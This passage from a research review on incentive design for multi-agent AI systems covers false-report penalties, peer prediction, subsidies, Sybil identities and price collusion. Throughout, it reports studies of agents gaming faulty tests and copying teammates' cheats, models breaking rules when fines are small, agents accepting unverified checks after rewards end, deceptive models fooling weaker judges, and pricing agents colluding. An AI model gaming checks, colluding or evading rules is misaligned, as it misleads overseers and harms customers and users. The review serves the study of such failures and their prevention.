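| **Marketing:** trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| given a hint about abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbots:** trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
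| given a hint about abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| **Fishery:** trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| given a hint about abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing false accusers gave the best result in five settings, all with agents whose instructions hinted at or ordered abuse. These agents filed so many false reports that they were soon removed. The same design had the worst score in the table, 0.72, with chatbots trained on bad data. Compliant agents and the checker both sometimes make mistakes, and under this design either kind of mistake can get a compliant agent removed.

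Escalation came first in four settings and second in seven, and its lowest score was 1.77. It reduces an agent's influence for making a false report but never removes the agent, so honest mistakes do less damage. The drawback is that bad agents stay until somebody else reports them, which can take longer. Ye and Steinhardt recommend escalation for designers who don't know in advance what kind of abuse to expect. This seems right, although a platform that already faces open abuse would do better to remove false accusers.

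In eight of the 12 settings, escalation also used less computing power for checks than checking every report did. But it used 71% more in the marketing game with agents told to abuse reports.

Small differences in the table don't mean much, because each score is an average over only eight simulation seeds. In a separate test with four seeds, escalation scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against the marketing agents trained on bad data, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against the chatbots told to win. The harsher design's collapse in the chatbot game is larger than these differences.

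The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence. Agents could see which agents the platform had banned, but they were not told directly whose reports the checker had confirmed or rejected. The scores therefore mostly measure how well each design filters out false reports. Agents that knew their own reliability might make fewer false reports, or might learn to manage their reliability more cleverly.

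Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents won't divide into good and bad, and that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checker. They also assume in their formulas that each agent sticks to a fixed mix of valid and false reports, and they don't account for groups that coordinate their accusations. They didn't test milder penalties, such as suspending agents or making them less visible, which would do less harm when applied wrongly but might also deter less.

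### When nobody can check the truth

The four improved designs all need a checker that can tell valid reports from false ones. Sometimes there is nothing to check against, for example when the only evidence is what each reviewer privately observed. *Peer prediction* pays reviewers for honesty by comparing their reports with each other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed it for product reviews, but the same calculation applies to agents that inspect each other's work.

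Paying inspectors for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure honest reports. Suppose half of all agents are good and half are bad, and an inspector finds the work satisfactory 85% of the time if the agent is good and 45% if it is bad. An inspector that sees poor work still thinks there is a 54% chance that a second inspector will see satisfactory work, so it is more likely to be paid if it lies and says the work was satisfactory.

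Miller and colleagues instead pay each inspector according to how well its report predicts the other's:

1. The platform turns the first inspector's report into a forecast. After a report of poor work, it puts the chance of a satisfactory second report at 54%. After a report of satisfactory work, it puts it at 71%.
2. The second inspector reports.
3. The first inspector receives the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that second report. The platform can add a constant so that payments are usually positive.

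An inspector that saw poor work now expects a score of −0.69 if it reports honestly and −0.75 if it lies. Honesty has the higher expected score because the forecast based on what the inspector saw is the most accurate available.

An inspector that wants a rival removed has the opposite incentive, to report good work as poor. In this example, lying lowers its average payment by only about 0.06 points. Miller and colleagues note that the platform can outweigh such a conflict of interest by multiplying all payments. If removing the rival is worth 1 point to the inspector, the payments have to be about 16 times as large. An honest inspector's pay would then vary by about 14 points depending on what the second inspector happened to see, which an agent with a small budget could find hard to accept.

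A more basic problem is that honesty is the best choice only for an inspector who expects the others to be honest. If all the others call everything satisfactory, an honest report predicts theirs no better than a dishonest one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that such uninformative equilibria always exist and often take reviewers less work.

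Later schemes, such as the one in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), compare reports across many tasks to make honesty at least as profitable as any other equilibrium. Gao and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when reviewers can coordinate on something easy to see. For example, students who grade each other's essays could all grade by length without reading anything. Copies of the same language model may be especially likely to detect the same superficial features, so they could coordinate without communicating.

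Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler method. With some probability, a trusted evaluator checks the same item, and the reviewer's pay depends on whether it agrees with that evaluator. Otherwise, the reviewer gets a fixed amount. Other reviewers' reports no longer affect its pay, so honesty can be its best choice whatever they do. Gao and colleagues prove that this method needs fewer trusted checks than adding such checks to the peer-prediction schemes they knew of, even though it provides a stronger guarantee.

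Peer prediction can still save money if trusted checks are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for comparing the two methods. A peer-prediction scheme scores 1 if it does as well as a given checking scheme with access to the truth about every task, and 0 if it does no better than random payments.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a weaker model predicts one answer with and without seeing another. The answer it sees scores higher the more it improves the prediction. The researchers prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. For models with differing beliefs, they prove an approximate version that holds for large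 and varied groups.

The peer prediction results are promising for platforms that can afford only weak checkers. When language models judged answers directly, they did worse than random guessing if the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger. But the models in these tests were answering questions, and none of them gained by having another removed. None of these studies tested peer prediction in a reporting system like Ye and Steinhardt's, where an agent that files a false report may gain far more from another's removal than it loses in payments.

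### Why catching a cheat may not stop the next one

Even accurate enforcement can fail if other agents learn from the offence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Under the rules, they had to report an impossible task and could not write code just to satisfy the test. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

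In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. That rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated.

One reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat. Rejection was also a weak sanction, because the agent lost only the rejected work. When the computer assigned the labels automatically, honesty did even worse, because correct code failed the faulty test and was rejected, while successful cheats were accepted. Under the earlier condition, (p − q)θ ≥ g, a larger penalty would have made cheating more attractive, because the penalty fell on honest agents more often than on cheats.

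Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised. Vaid didn't test the reversal and the penalty separately.

News of a penalty had a much larger effect in a different experiment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models recommend suppliers for a company. A regulation favoured environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the threat of enforcement was weak, telling the model that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the effect was statistically clear in only two models.

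Okamoto and colleagues' results may differ from Vaid's because the agents saw different things. Okamoto's models learned about the fine but not about a new way to break the rule, and they could comply by spending more of the company's money. Vaid's agents saw working code for a cheat, and no honest solution would have passed the test. This suggests announcing penalties without showing how the offender cheated, although neither study tested that directly.

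Announcing a penalty that is too small can backfire. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when simply told to use certified suppliers. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% with likely audits and a fine of $7,200. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the smaller fine would only have cancelled out the saving even if an audit were certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The researchers suggest leaving the amounts out of the prompt for models that react this way. That may work for a while, but agents that can look up the fine will find out anyway, and then only a larger fine would help.

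Whether cheating takes hold in a group depends on how much honest work is available to copy. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, model a chain of agents in which each sees several successful submissions from the one before. They show that a small amount of cheating grows if

number of submissions seen × chance of copying when one of them is a cheat ÷ chance of succeeding honestly

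is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it succeeds honestly 80% of the time, the result is about 0.6 and cheating disappears. If the tasks are so hard that it succeeds honestly only 30% of the time, the result is about 1.7 and cheating spreads.

Review can reverse this if it blocks a larger share of cheats than of honest work. In the second case, a reviewer that blocks 90% of cheats and 20% of honest solutions lowers the result from about 1.7 to 0.2, while one that blocks half of each leaves it unchanged. The AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested stopped most cheats, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic test, so a designer should probably hide the test result from them.

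Early warnings also help. When Vaid left the submissions unlabelled, an honest agent's message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it was unlabelled. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also work, but this is untested.

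Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models may behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings and reporting systems depend on some agents speaking up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had shared, and the behaviour seems to have spread through the group. The Foundation found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that most of the agents who found the shared message board were already looking for ways to cheat, which would leave few honest agents who could report the cheating. A platform in that position would need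 its own checks, because rules for weighing reports don't help when no agent files one.

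## How can subsidies distort the behaviour they are meant to encourage?

A subsidy gives agents less reason to accuse each other than a sanction does, but it gives them a reason to do whatever earns the payment, which may not be what the institution wanted. In the grid simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, payments to plain cooperators helped them displace the players who punished defectors.

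### Paying for what is easy to measure

Most work has several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 *multitask* model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and more effort on one can make it harder to put effort into the others. When it does, paying for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an agent spends x hours writing answers and y hours checking them. An hour of checking covers an hour's worth of answers, and unchecked answers are useless. The agent values each hour of either task at 3 points, perhaps because its developer trained it to want the job done. Its effort costs it (x² + y² + xy)/2 points, where the last term makes each task more expensive the more it does of the other. An institution now adds a subsidy of θ points per hour of writing. The agent does more of each task until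 another hour costs as much as it brings in:

x + y/2 = 3 + θ and y + x/2 = 3,

which gives x = 2 + 4θ/3 and y = 2 − 2θ/3.

| Subsidy per hour of writing | Hours writing | Hours checking | Hours of useful answers | Cost to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

At the highest subsidy, the institution gets three times as many answers and can't use any of them.

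One remedy is to pay a fixed amount regardless of output. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. In the example, a fixed payment would leave useful answers at the original 2 hours. Another remedy is to pay for both tasks. A subsidy of 1.5 points per hour for each would lead to 3 hours of writing and 3 of checking. It would cost 9 points, plus the cost of measuring the checking.

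The measure is even less reliable if the agent can influence it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies paid advisers, such as an AI agent that recommends a supplier and is paid according to a later evaluation. The advice should affect the decision, but if it also affects the evaluation, the adviser partly determines its own pay.

Suppose an adviser's payment can vary by up to L points, and its report can change the probability of any evaluation result by at most ε. Della Penna proves that this influence reduces the gain from honest advice by at most 2Lε. With L = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 1 point. If the adviser would otherwise gain 0.8 points from honesty, it may do better by lying. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but they can't outweigh its influence over its own evaluation, because doubling them raises the gain from honesty to 1.6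 points and the possible loss to 2.

The remedy is to evaluate each adviser using evidence that its own report can't affect, such as hidden tests or later audits. An institution that can't do this for every payment can do it for a random sample. Using such evidence for half of the payments halves the adviser's influence.

Checks also worked in a simulation in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), where a system that combined verification with rewards based on past performance cut the rate at which agents gamed the measure from 33% to 12%. But in Su's model, an agent always claims success if there is a bonus and nobody checks. The simulation therefore shows that checks can reduce gaming, but doesn't show how many real agents would game a measure.

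### Creating the problem in order to solve it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could destroy this gas cheaply and sell the resulting carbon credits to industrialised countries. According to *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, the credits could bring in five times as much profit as the refrigerant.

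Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits than when they could. In some cases, the crediting rules, rather than demand, seemed to determine how much refrigerant a factory made.

In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported something similar at Russian factories that earned credits under a related scheme for destroying HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one factory rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the factory could earn credits. Schneider estimated that the Russian factories received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* adds that three projects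 removed safeguards from their documents before they increased production.

An agent that writes software and receives a bounty for each fault it repairs would have the same incentive.

Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that the institution needs to do more than find out which projects are genuine. In a numerical version of Calel's game, a developer can build a plant that emits 10 tonnes of gas and earns 3 points less than the developer's next best option. Equipment costing 2 points would cut emissions to 1 tonne, and each tonne avoided would earn a credit worth 1 point. With 9 credits, the developer ends up with 4 points more than with that option.

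The board that issues the credits knows all this and would prefer that the plant didn't exist. But once the developer has built it, refusing the credits means 10 tonnes of emissions instead of 1. The board therefore issues them, and the developer builds the plant because it expects this.

Calel's board ignores what happens to the credits, though. Each credit lets its buyer emit a tonne elsewhere, so issuing them could lead to 1 tonne of emissions at the plant and 9 elsewhere. A board that counted those 9 tonnes would gain nothing by giving in.

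Calel also argues that repeating the game wouldn't help, however patient the players are, but this seems too strong. Suppose developers stay away as long as the board has never given in, but always build once it has. Refusing then leads to 9 extra tonnes once, while giving in leads to 1 extra tonne in every later round. By the reasoning in the second section, the board should refuse if its discount factor δ is at least 0.9. In practice, the board did suspend the crediting method for HFC-23 in 2010, after its technical panel confirmed loopholes. Carbon Market Watch (2011) had asked for the review under its earlier name, CDM Watch.

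Schneider proposed issuing credits for only part of the gas that a factory destroys. In the example, 3 credits would cover the equipment at a plant that existed anyway, but nobody would build a plant to earn them. Anything between 2 and 5 credits would work. But the board has to know each plant's costs to choose the number, and those costs may change.

If the board can't commit to refusing, Calel prefers an international fund that pays directly for destroying the gas. This removes the profit from producing more of it, but someone has to finance the fund and check the bills.

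The overall harm from the Clean Development Mechanism's HFC-23 projects is less clear, because the rules also left some real reductions without credits, which may have roughly offset the excess credits.

### One payment for each copy

A programme that pays people or firms can usually count them, but AI agents are harder to count because their abilities can be copied at almost no cost (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). Proofs of identity that rely on a person's body or social ties don't work for AI agents. Creating many identities to gain an advantage is called a *Sybil attack*.

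Suppose a platform pays each registered agent 1.5 points for every round in which it cooperates. At δ = 0.8, those payments are worth 7.5 points today, so an owner gains by registering another copy if creating and running it costs less than 7.5 points. The copies can cooperate with each other at no cost to the owner.

A fixed subsidy budget limits what the platform spends but can also remove the incentive to cooperate. If ten agents share 15 points, each gets 1.5, which outweighs the one-point gain from defecting. If one owner then adds ten copies of its agent, each identity gets only 0.75 points. The owner collects 8.25 points across its eleven identities, while the other nine agents each receive too little to outweigh the gain from defecting.

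*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of almost 90 agents per owner. This doesn't show that the owners were abusing a subsidy.

Economists call a payment rule *false-name-proof* if no participant can gain by using several identities. Many otherwise good rules fail this test. One common rule for hiring a team pays each member the cost of the best alternative without it, minus the costs of the other members. Suppose an agent can do a job for 4 points and its only rival would need 10. The agent gets 10 points. If it registers as two agents that each do half the job for 2 points, each identity gets 10 − 2 = 8, for a total of 16. With ten identities, the total is 64. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) looks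 for rules that avoid this problem.

The simplest remedy is a fixed price for the whole job, however many agents do it. But at a price of 7 points, the buyer would lose an agent whose costs were 8, even if the job was worth 12. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that a similar loss is unavoidable in auctions where bidders can buy combinations of goods, because no false-name-proof auction always gives the goods to those who value them most. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stricter requirement, under which a bidder can also abandon some of its identities after seeing the result. Such withdrawals seem realistic for AI agents, since copies are easy to discard.

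Copies can also help an owner win a prize. Public leaderboards rank AI models by asking users to choose between pairs of answers, and luck affects the result. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a producer can improve its chance of coming first by submitting the same model twice, because each copy gets its own random set of votes.

Under their remedy, producers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a producer's ranking of two models, both get the lower of their two scores. A producer with two copies therefore always gets the score of the copy it ranked first, as if it had submitted only that one. In simulations where producers sometimes ranked their own models wrongly, the method still made copying unprofitable and improved the overall ranking. However, the platform has to know which models belong to the same producer.

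An agent doesn't always profit from copying itself. In the market studied in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), an agent that wins a task profits from the gap between its own bid and the next best, so a perfect copy bidding the same amount would eliminate the profit. Subsidies encourage copying mainly when they go to each identity regardless of what the others offer.

There are several ways to make identities more expensive:

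- **Charge for registration.** In the example, a fee of 7.5 points would deter copies, but it would also take back everything the subsidy pays to honest agents. The scheme would then resemble the deposit in the first section.
- **Verify the owner.** *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a person or company whose identity has been checked. The platform could then pay each owner once, but it would have to exclude owners who can't or won't prove who they are.
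- **Limit payments through trusted links.** *AgentValve* (2026) caps what a group of false identities can obtain according to the group's connections to the rest of the market. Adding identities inside the group doesn't raise the cap. Honest newcomers with few connections would probably find it harder to get paid, too.

Looking for agents that behave alike is less reliable. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes that independent observations can produce identical reports, and that one observation can be reworded to look like several.

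### When payment displaces other motives

People often cooperate for reasons other than money, and an incentive can weaken those reasons, an effect known as *crowding out*. In the day-care study mentioned in the last section (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), six of ten Israeli centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, which suggests that the parents' earlier sense of obligation hadn't recovered.

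Subsidies can displace people's social motives. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often had this effect, although they sometimes strengthened those motives. People may infer something about the person who set the incentive, see a moral choice as a commercial one, or feel controlled. Incentives can also affect which motives people develop over time.

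A subsidy can reduce cooperation if it weakens a player's sense of obligation. Suppose a player gains 1 point by defecting but feels an obligation to cooperate worth 1.2 points. It cooperates without being paid. If any payment at all reduces the obligation to 0.4 points, then the obligation and a subsidy of 0.3 points are together worth only 0.7 points, so the player defects. The institution has to pay at least 0.6 points to restore the cooperation it previously got without paying. If the obligation doesn't recover, the institution has to keep paying.

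AI agents may not have motives that a payment could displace. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay won't work on them unless developers give them some form of self-interest, which could make them less safe. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training by reward can teach an agent only that breaking a norm brings a penalty. An agent trained this way would already weigh the penalty for breaking any rule against the benefit, as the day-care parents did with the fine.

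The closest direct test is the supplier experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, in which a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash much less likely to follow a rule and lowered Gemma 4 31B's compliance from 100% to 48%. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally instead of as a command, mentioning weak enforcement lowered compliance from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 71% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.2. But five of the twelve models followed the command every time, with or without the small fine. These models may see a rule as more than a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it, or training may have made them willing to break it only for a very large gain.

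This isn't clear evidence of crowding out, because the prompt with the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. A model might have assumed strict enforcement before seeing that prompt, then lowered its estimate of the chance of an audit. Researchers could separate the two explanations by announcing the fine without describing the audits, then removing it to see whether compliance recovers.

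Few experiments have tested paying language models, and they mostly measure effort rather than cooperation. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost, but more resources can improve performance without acting as an incentive. By contrast, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts offering external rewards raised models' self-reported motivation, and that models with higher self-reported motivation also performed better. Neither finding shows whether a subsidy would make an already cooperative agent less cooperative.

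The simplest precaution is to pay either enough to outweigh the gain from defecting or nothing at all. Paying enough can be expensive, and paying nothing leaves the institution dependent on motives it can't easily observe.

### When the payments stop

Subsidies can change the behaviour of simple learners. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a subsidy led a reinforcement learner to take a longer, less polluting route. Such a change does not show whether the new behaviour will last after the payments end.

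Baumann and colleagues tested this with the planner from the first section. The two learners played 4,000 rounds with the planner and another 4,000 after it was switched off. The table gives the probability that both cooperated at the end:

| | Never had the planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
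| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

As the first section explained, cooperation can continue without incentives in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, a player gains half a point by defecting on a cooperator, but the other player still does better by cooperating than by retaliating. The results varied widely between runs.

One remedy is to leave the planner on, which may require only small payments once defection is rare. But the planner was much less effective when it had to estimate the effects of its payments from samples of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell to 61%, and the average payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points per round.

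Payments could also start a cooperative relationship that the players can then sustain themselves. In the third section, the choice between grim trigger and always defecting had two equilibria, much like a stag hunt. A temporary subsidy could move players to the cooperative equilibrium, provided they keep meeting and remember what happened.

Language-model agents may have a different reason to keep doing what a subsidy taught them. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then accept or reject the other's check. The rules required them to reject any check unless they had seen its complete log, but the logs were too long to send. A reward for correct verdicts nevertheless taught them to accept. After being told that the rewards had ended, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 97% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% for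 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping their memories ended the behaviour completely.

This subsidy encouraged the agents to break a rule, so it was harmful that its effect persisted after the rewards stopped. The effect of a subsidy for cooperation might not last as well, because these agents lost nothing by continuing to accept, whereas a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma gives up a point every round. The test also lasted only five episodes. Still, it suggests that an institution that withdraws a badly designed subsidy may also have to remove the agents' record of it, which could erase useful information.

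A subsidy can also stop working when payoffs change, even if the institution keeps paying it. A payment of 1.5 points is enough when defecting gains 1 point, but not if all payoffs double and defecting gains 2. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO, the contracts section's method for agents to learn to reward each other, stopped sustaining cooperation after this kind of change.

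Their alternative bases payments on differences in what agents earn. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours, and each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward. If a defector earns 3 points and its victim has been averaging 0, the difference of −3 reduces the defector's reward to 0 and raises the victim's to 3. The transfer doubles if all payoffs double, and it is zero if both players cooperate and earn the same.

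Altmann and colleagues prove that this method makes cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. The method also relies on agents to follow the procedure, since a defector could avoid the transfer by not reporting its reward. A central planner could instead keep adjusting its payments to the agents' behaviour, as in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), but it would need to observe that behaviour continuously.

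### Steering learners into paying the planner

Baumann and colleagues' planner tries to maximise the learners' total payoff, but its method would work just as well for a selfish aim. Suppose two learners already cooperate and earn 2 points each per round, and the planner aims to collect 1 point from each. At first, it could return 1.5 points for every point it receives. Once the learners usually gave the point, the planner could stop these rewards and take 1.5 points from any learner that refused. A learner would be left with 1 point if it gave and 0.5 if it refused, so it would keep giving. The planner would then collect almost 1 point per learner per round and rarely have to punish anyone.

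This is extortion, and it has the same structure as the planner's method for teaching cooperation. But cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, while the extortion lowers it from 2 to 1. A simple learner doesn't distinguish the two, because it only compares the payoffs of its own actions.

A more sophisticated agent could ignore threats that leave it worse off than it would be without the planner. It would then accept the incentives for cooperation but reject the demand for money. But the agent would have to work out what would happen without the planner, and it would lose half a point per round for as long as the planner kept punishing it. The same rule could lead a polluter to ignore a reasonable fine.

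Restricting the planner might be safer. Baumann and colleagues tested a version that could only move points from one learner to the other, so it couldn't keep any for itself. Both learners still cooperated 91% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 99% in Chicken, but only 69% in the stag hunt, with large differences between runs. Redistribution works badly in the stag hunt because the planner needs to make mutual defection less attractive to both learners at once. Even this planner could favour one learner, so the learners would still need to agree on who controls it and what it may demand.

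## Can sanctions break up collusion among AI agents?

A planner can use the same method to teach learners to cooperate or to extort money from them. Threats of future punishment can also serve good or harmful ends. Two sellers, for example, can use such threats to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Economists call this *collusion*, which is cooperation that benefits the players by harming outsiders.

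If the players in the prisoner's dilemma used so far are sellers, cooperating can mean charging a high price and defecting can mean undercutting. High prices raise the sellers' total from 2 points to 4. If customers lose 3 points as a result, sellers and customers together are worse off by 1. The earlier measure of social welfare leaves out the customers' loss because it covers only the players and whoever pays for the incentives.

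To break up the arrangement, an authority only has to make one seller want to undercut. Suppose it takes an average of f points from each seller in every round in which both charge high prices. Under the grim trigger, a seller that keeps its price high gets (2 − f)/(1 − δ), while one that undercuts still gets 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting is better if

f > 2δ − 1.

At δ = 0.8, an average fine of just over 0.6 points is enough to break up collusion, even though colluding earns each seller an extra point per round. But the sellers could avoid this fine by taking turns to undercut each other. This would earn each of them an average of 1.5 points per round, and at δ = 0.8 neither would gain by breaking the arrangement. The authority therefore has to look for patterns over time as well as high prices.

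### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear evidence that pricing programs could learn to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each seller had charged. It started by choosing at random, then experimented less and less. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

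On a scale where 0 is the profit from competition and 1 is the profit from a monopoly, pairs of programs earned profits of between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main setting, profits fell from 0.85 with two programs to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Programs that gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35) earned 0.16.

High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to undercut for a single period, and then let both continue. The rival cut its own price in response. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the rival typically cut to about 1.54, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

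This resembles Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, with a milder punishment and a slower return to cooperation. It also creates a legal problem, because competition law typically targets explicit agreements and these programs never made one.

### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same way and found the same pattern after a price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival started a similar price war in 960 of the pairs. In about nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point. The return to high prices after a price cut may therefore just be what a pair does after any disturbance.

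They also calculated how much each program could gain by playing the best response to its partner's fixed strategy. A single price cut rarely raised profits, but the best longer plan raised them by an average of 17.5%. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such plans. On this account, prices stay high because the programs don't try deviations that would be profitable even after the rival responds.

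Calvano and colleagues found that their programs missed only 0.2% of the available profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation checked single departures from a strategy but not whole plans. Training also explains part of the gap. In five pairs trained until their behaviour settled, as in the original study, the missed gain was 10.4%.

Other learning algorithms may learn real punishment rules. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers respond to any price cut by returning permanently to competitive prices. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for exactly one period.

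When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the programs' score on a similar price scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Making sellers change or retrain their programs could therefore disrupt collusion, at least for a while. But in the original study, rematched programs that kept learning partly recovered their high profits over tens of thousands of periods.

A fine can work under either explanation, as long as the programs are still learning when they are fined. A program that has stopped learning would keep incurring the fine. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms lost points for charging more than the market average. Large enough penalties reduced collusion almost to zero.

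### A public rulebook with enforcement

Language models can collude much sooner. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two copies of a DeepSeek model settled on prices 22% above the competitive level after about 195 rounds.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions against agents that divided a market between them. Each agent ran a firm that could make two goods, and in every round it chose how much of each to produce. The price of each good fell as its total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. One firm could make the first good for $40 and the second for $50, while the other firm had the opposite costs.

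If the highest possible price is $100, firms that compete normally each supply about 64% of the good they make more cheaply, and its price is about $63. If each firm instead leaves one good entirely to the other, the most profitable price is $70.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with two copies of one model and three with different models. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition:

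- **No rules:** the agents only had to maximise profit.
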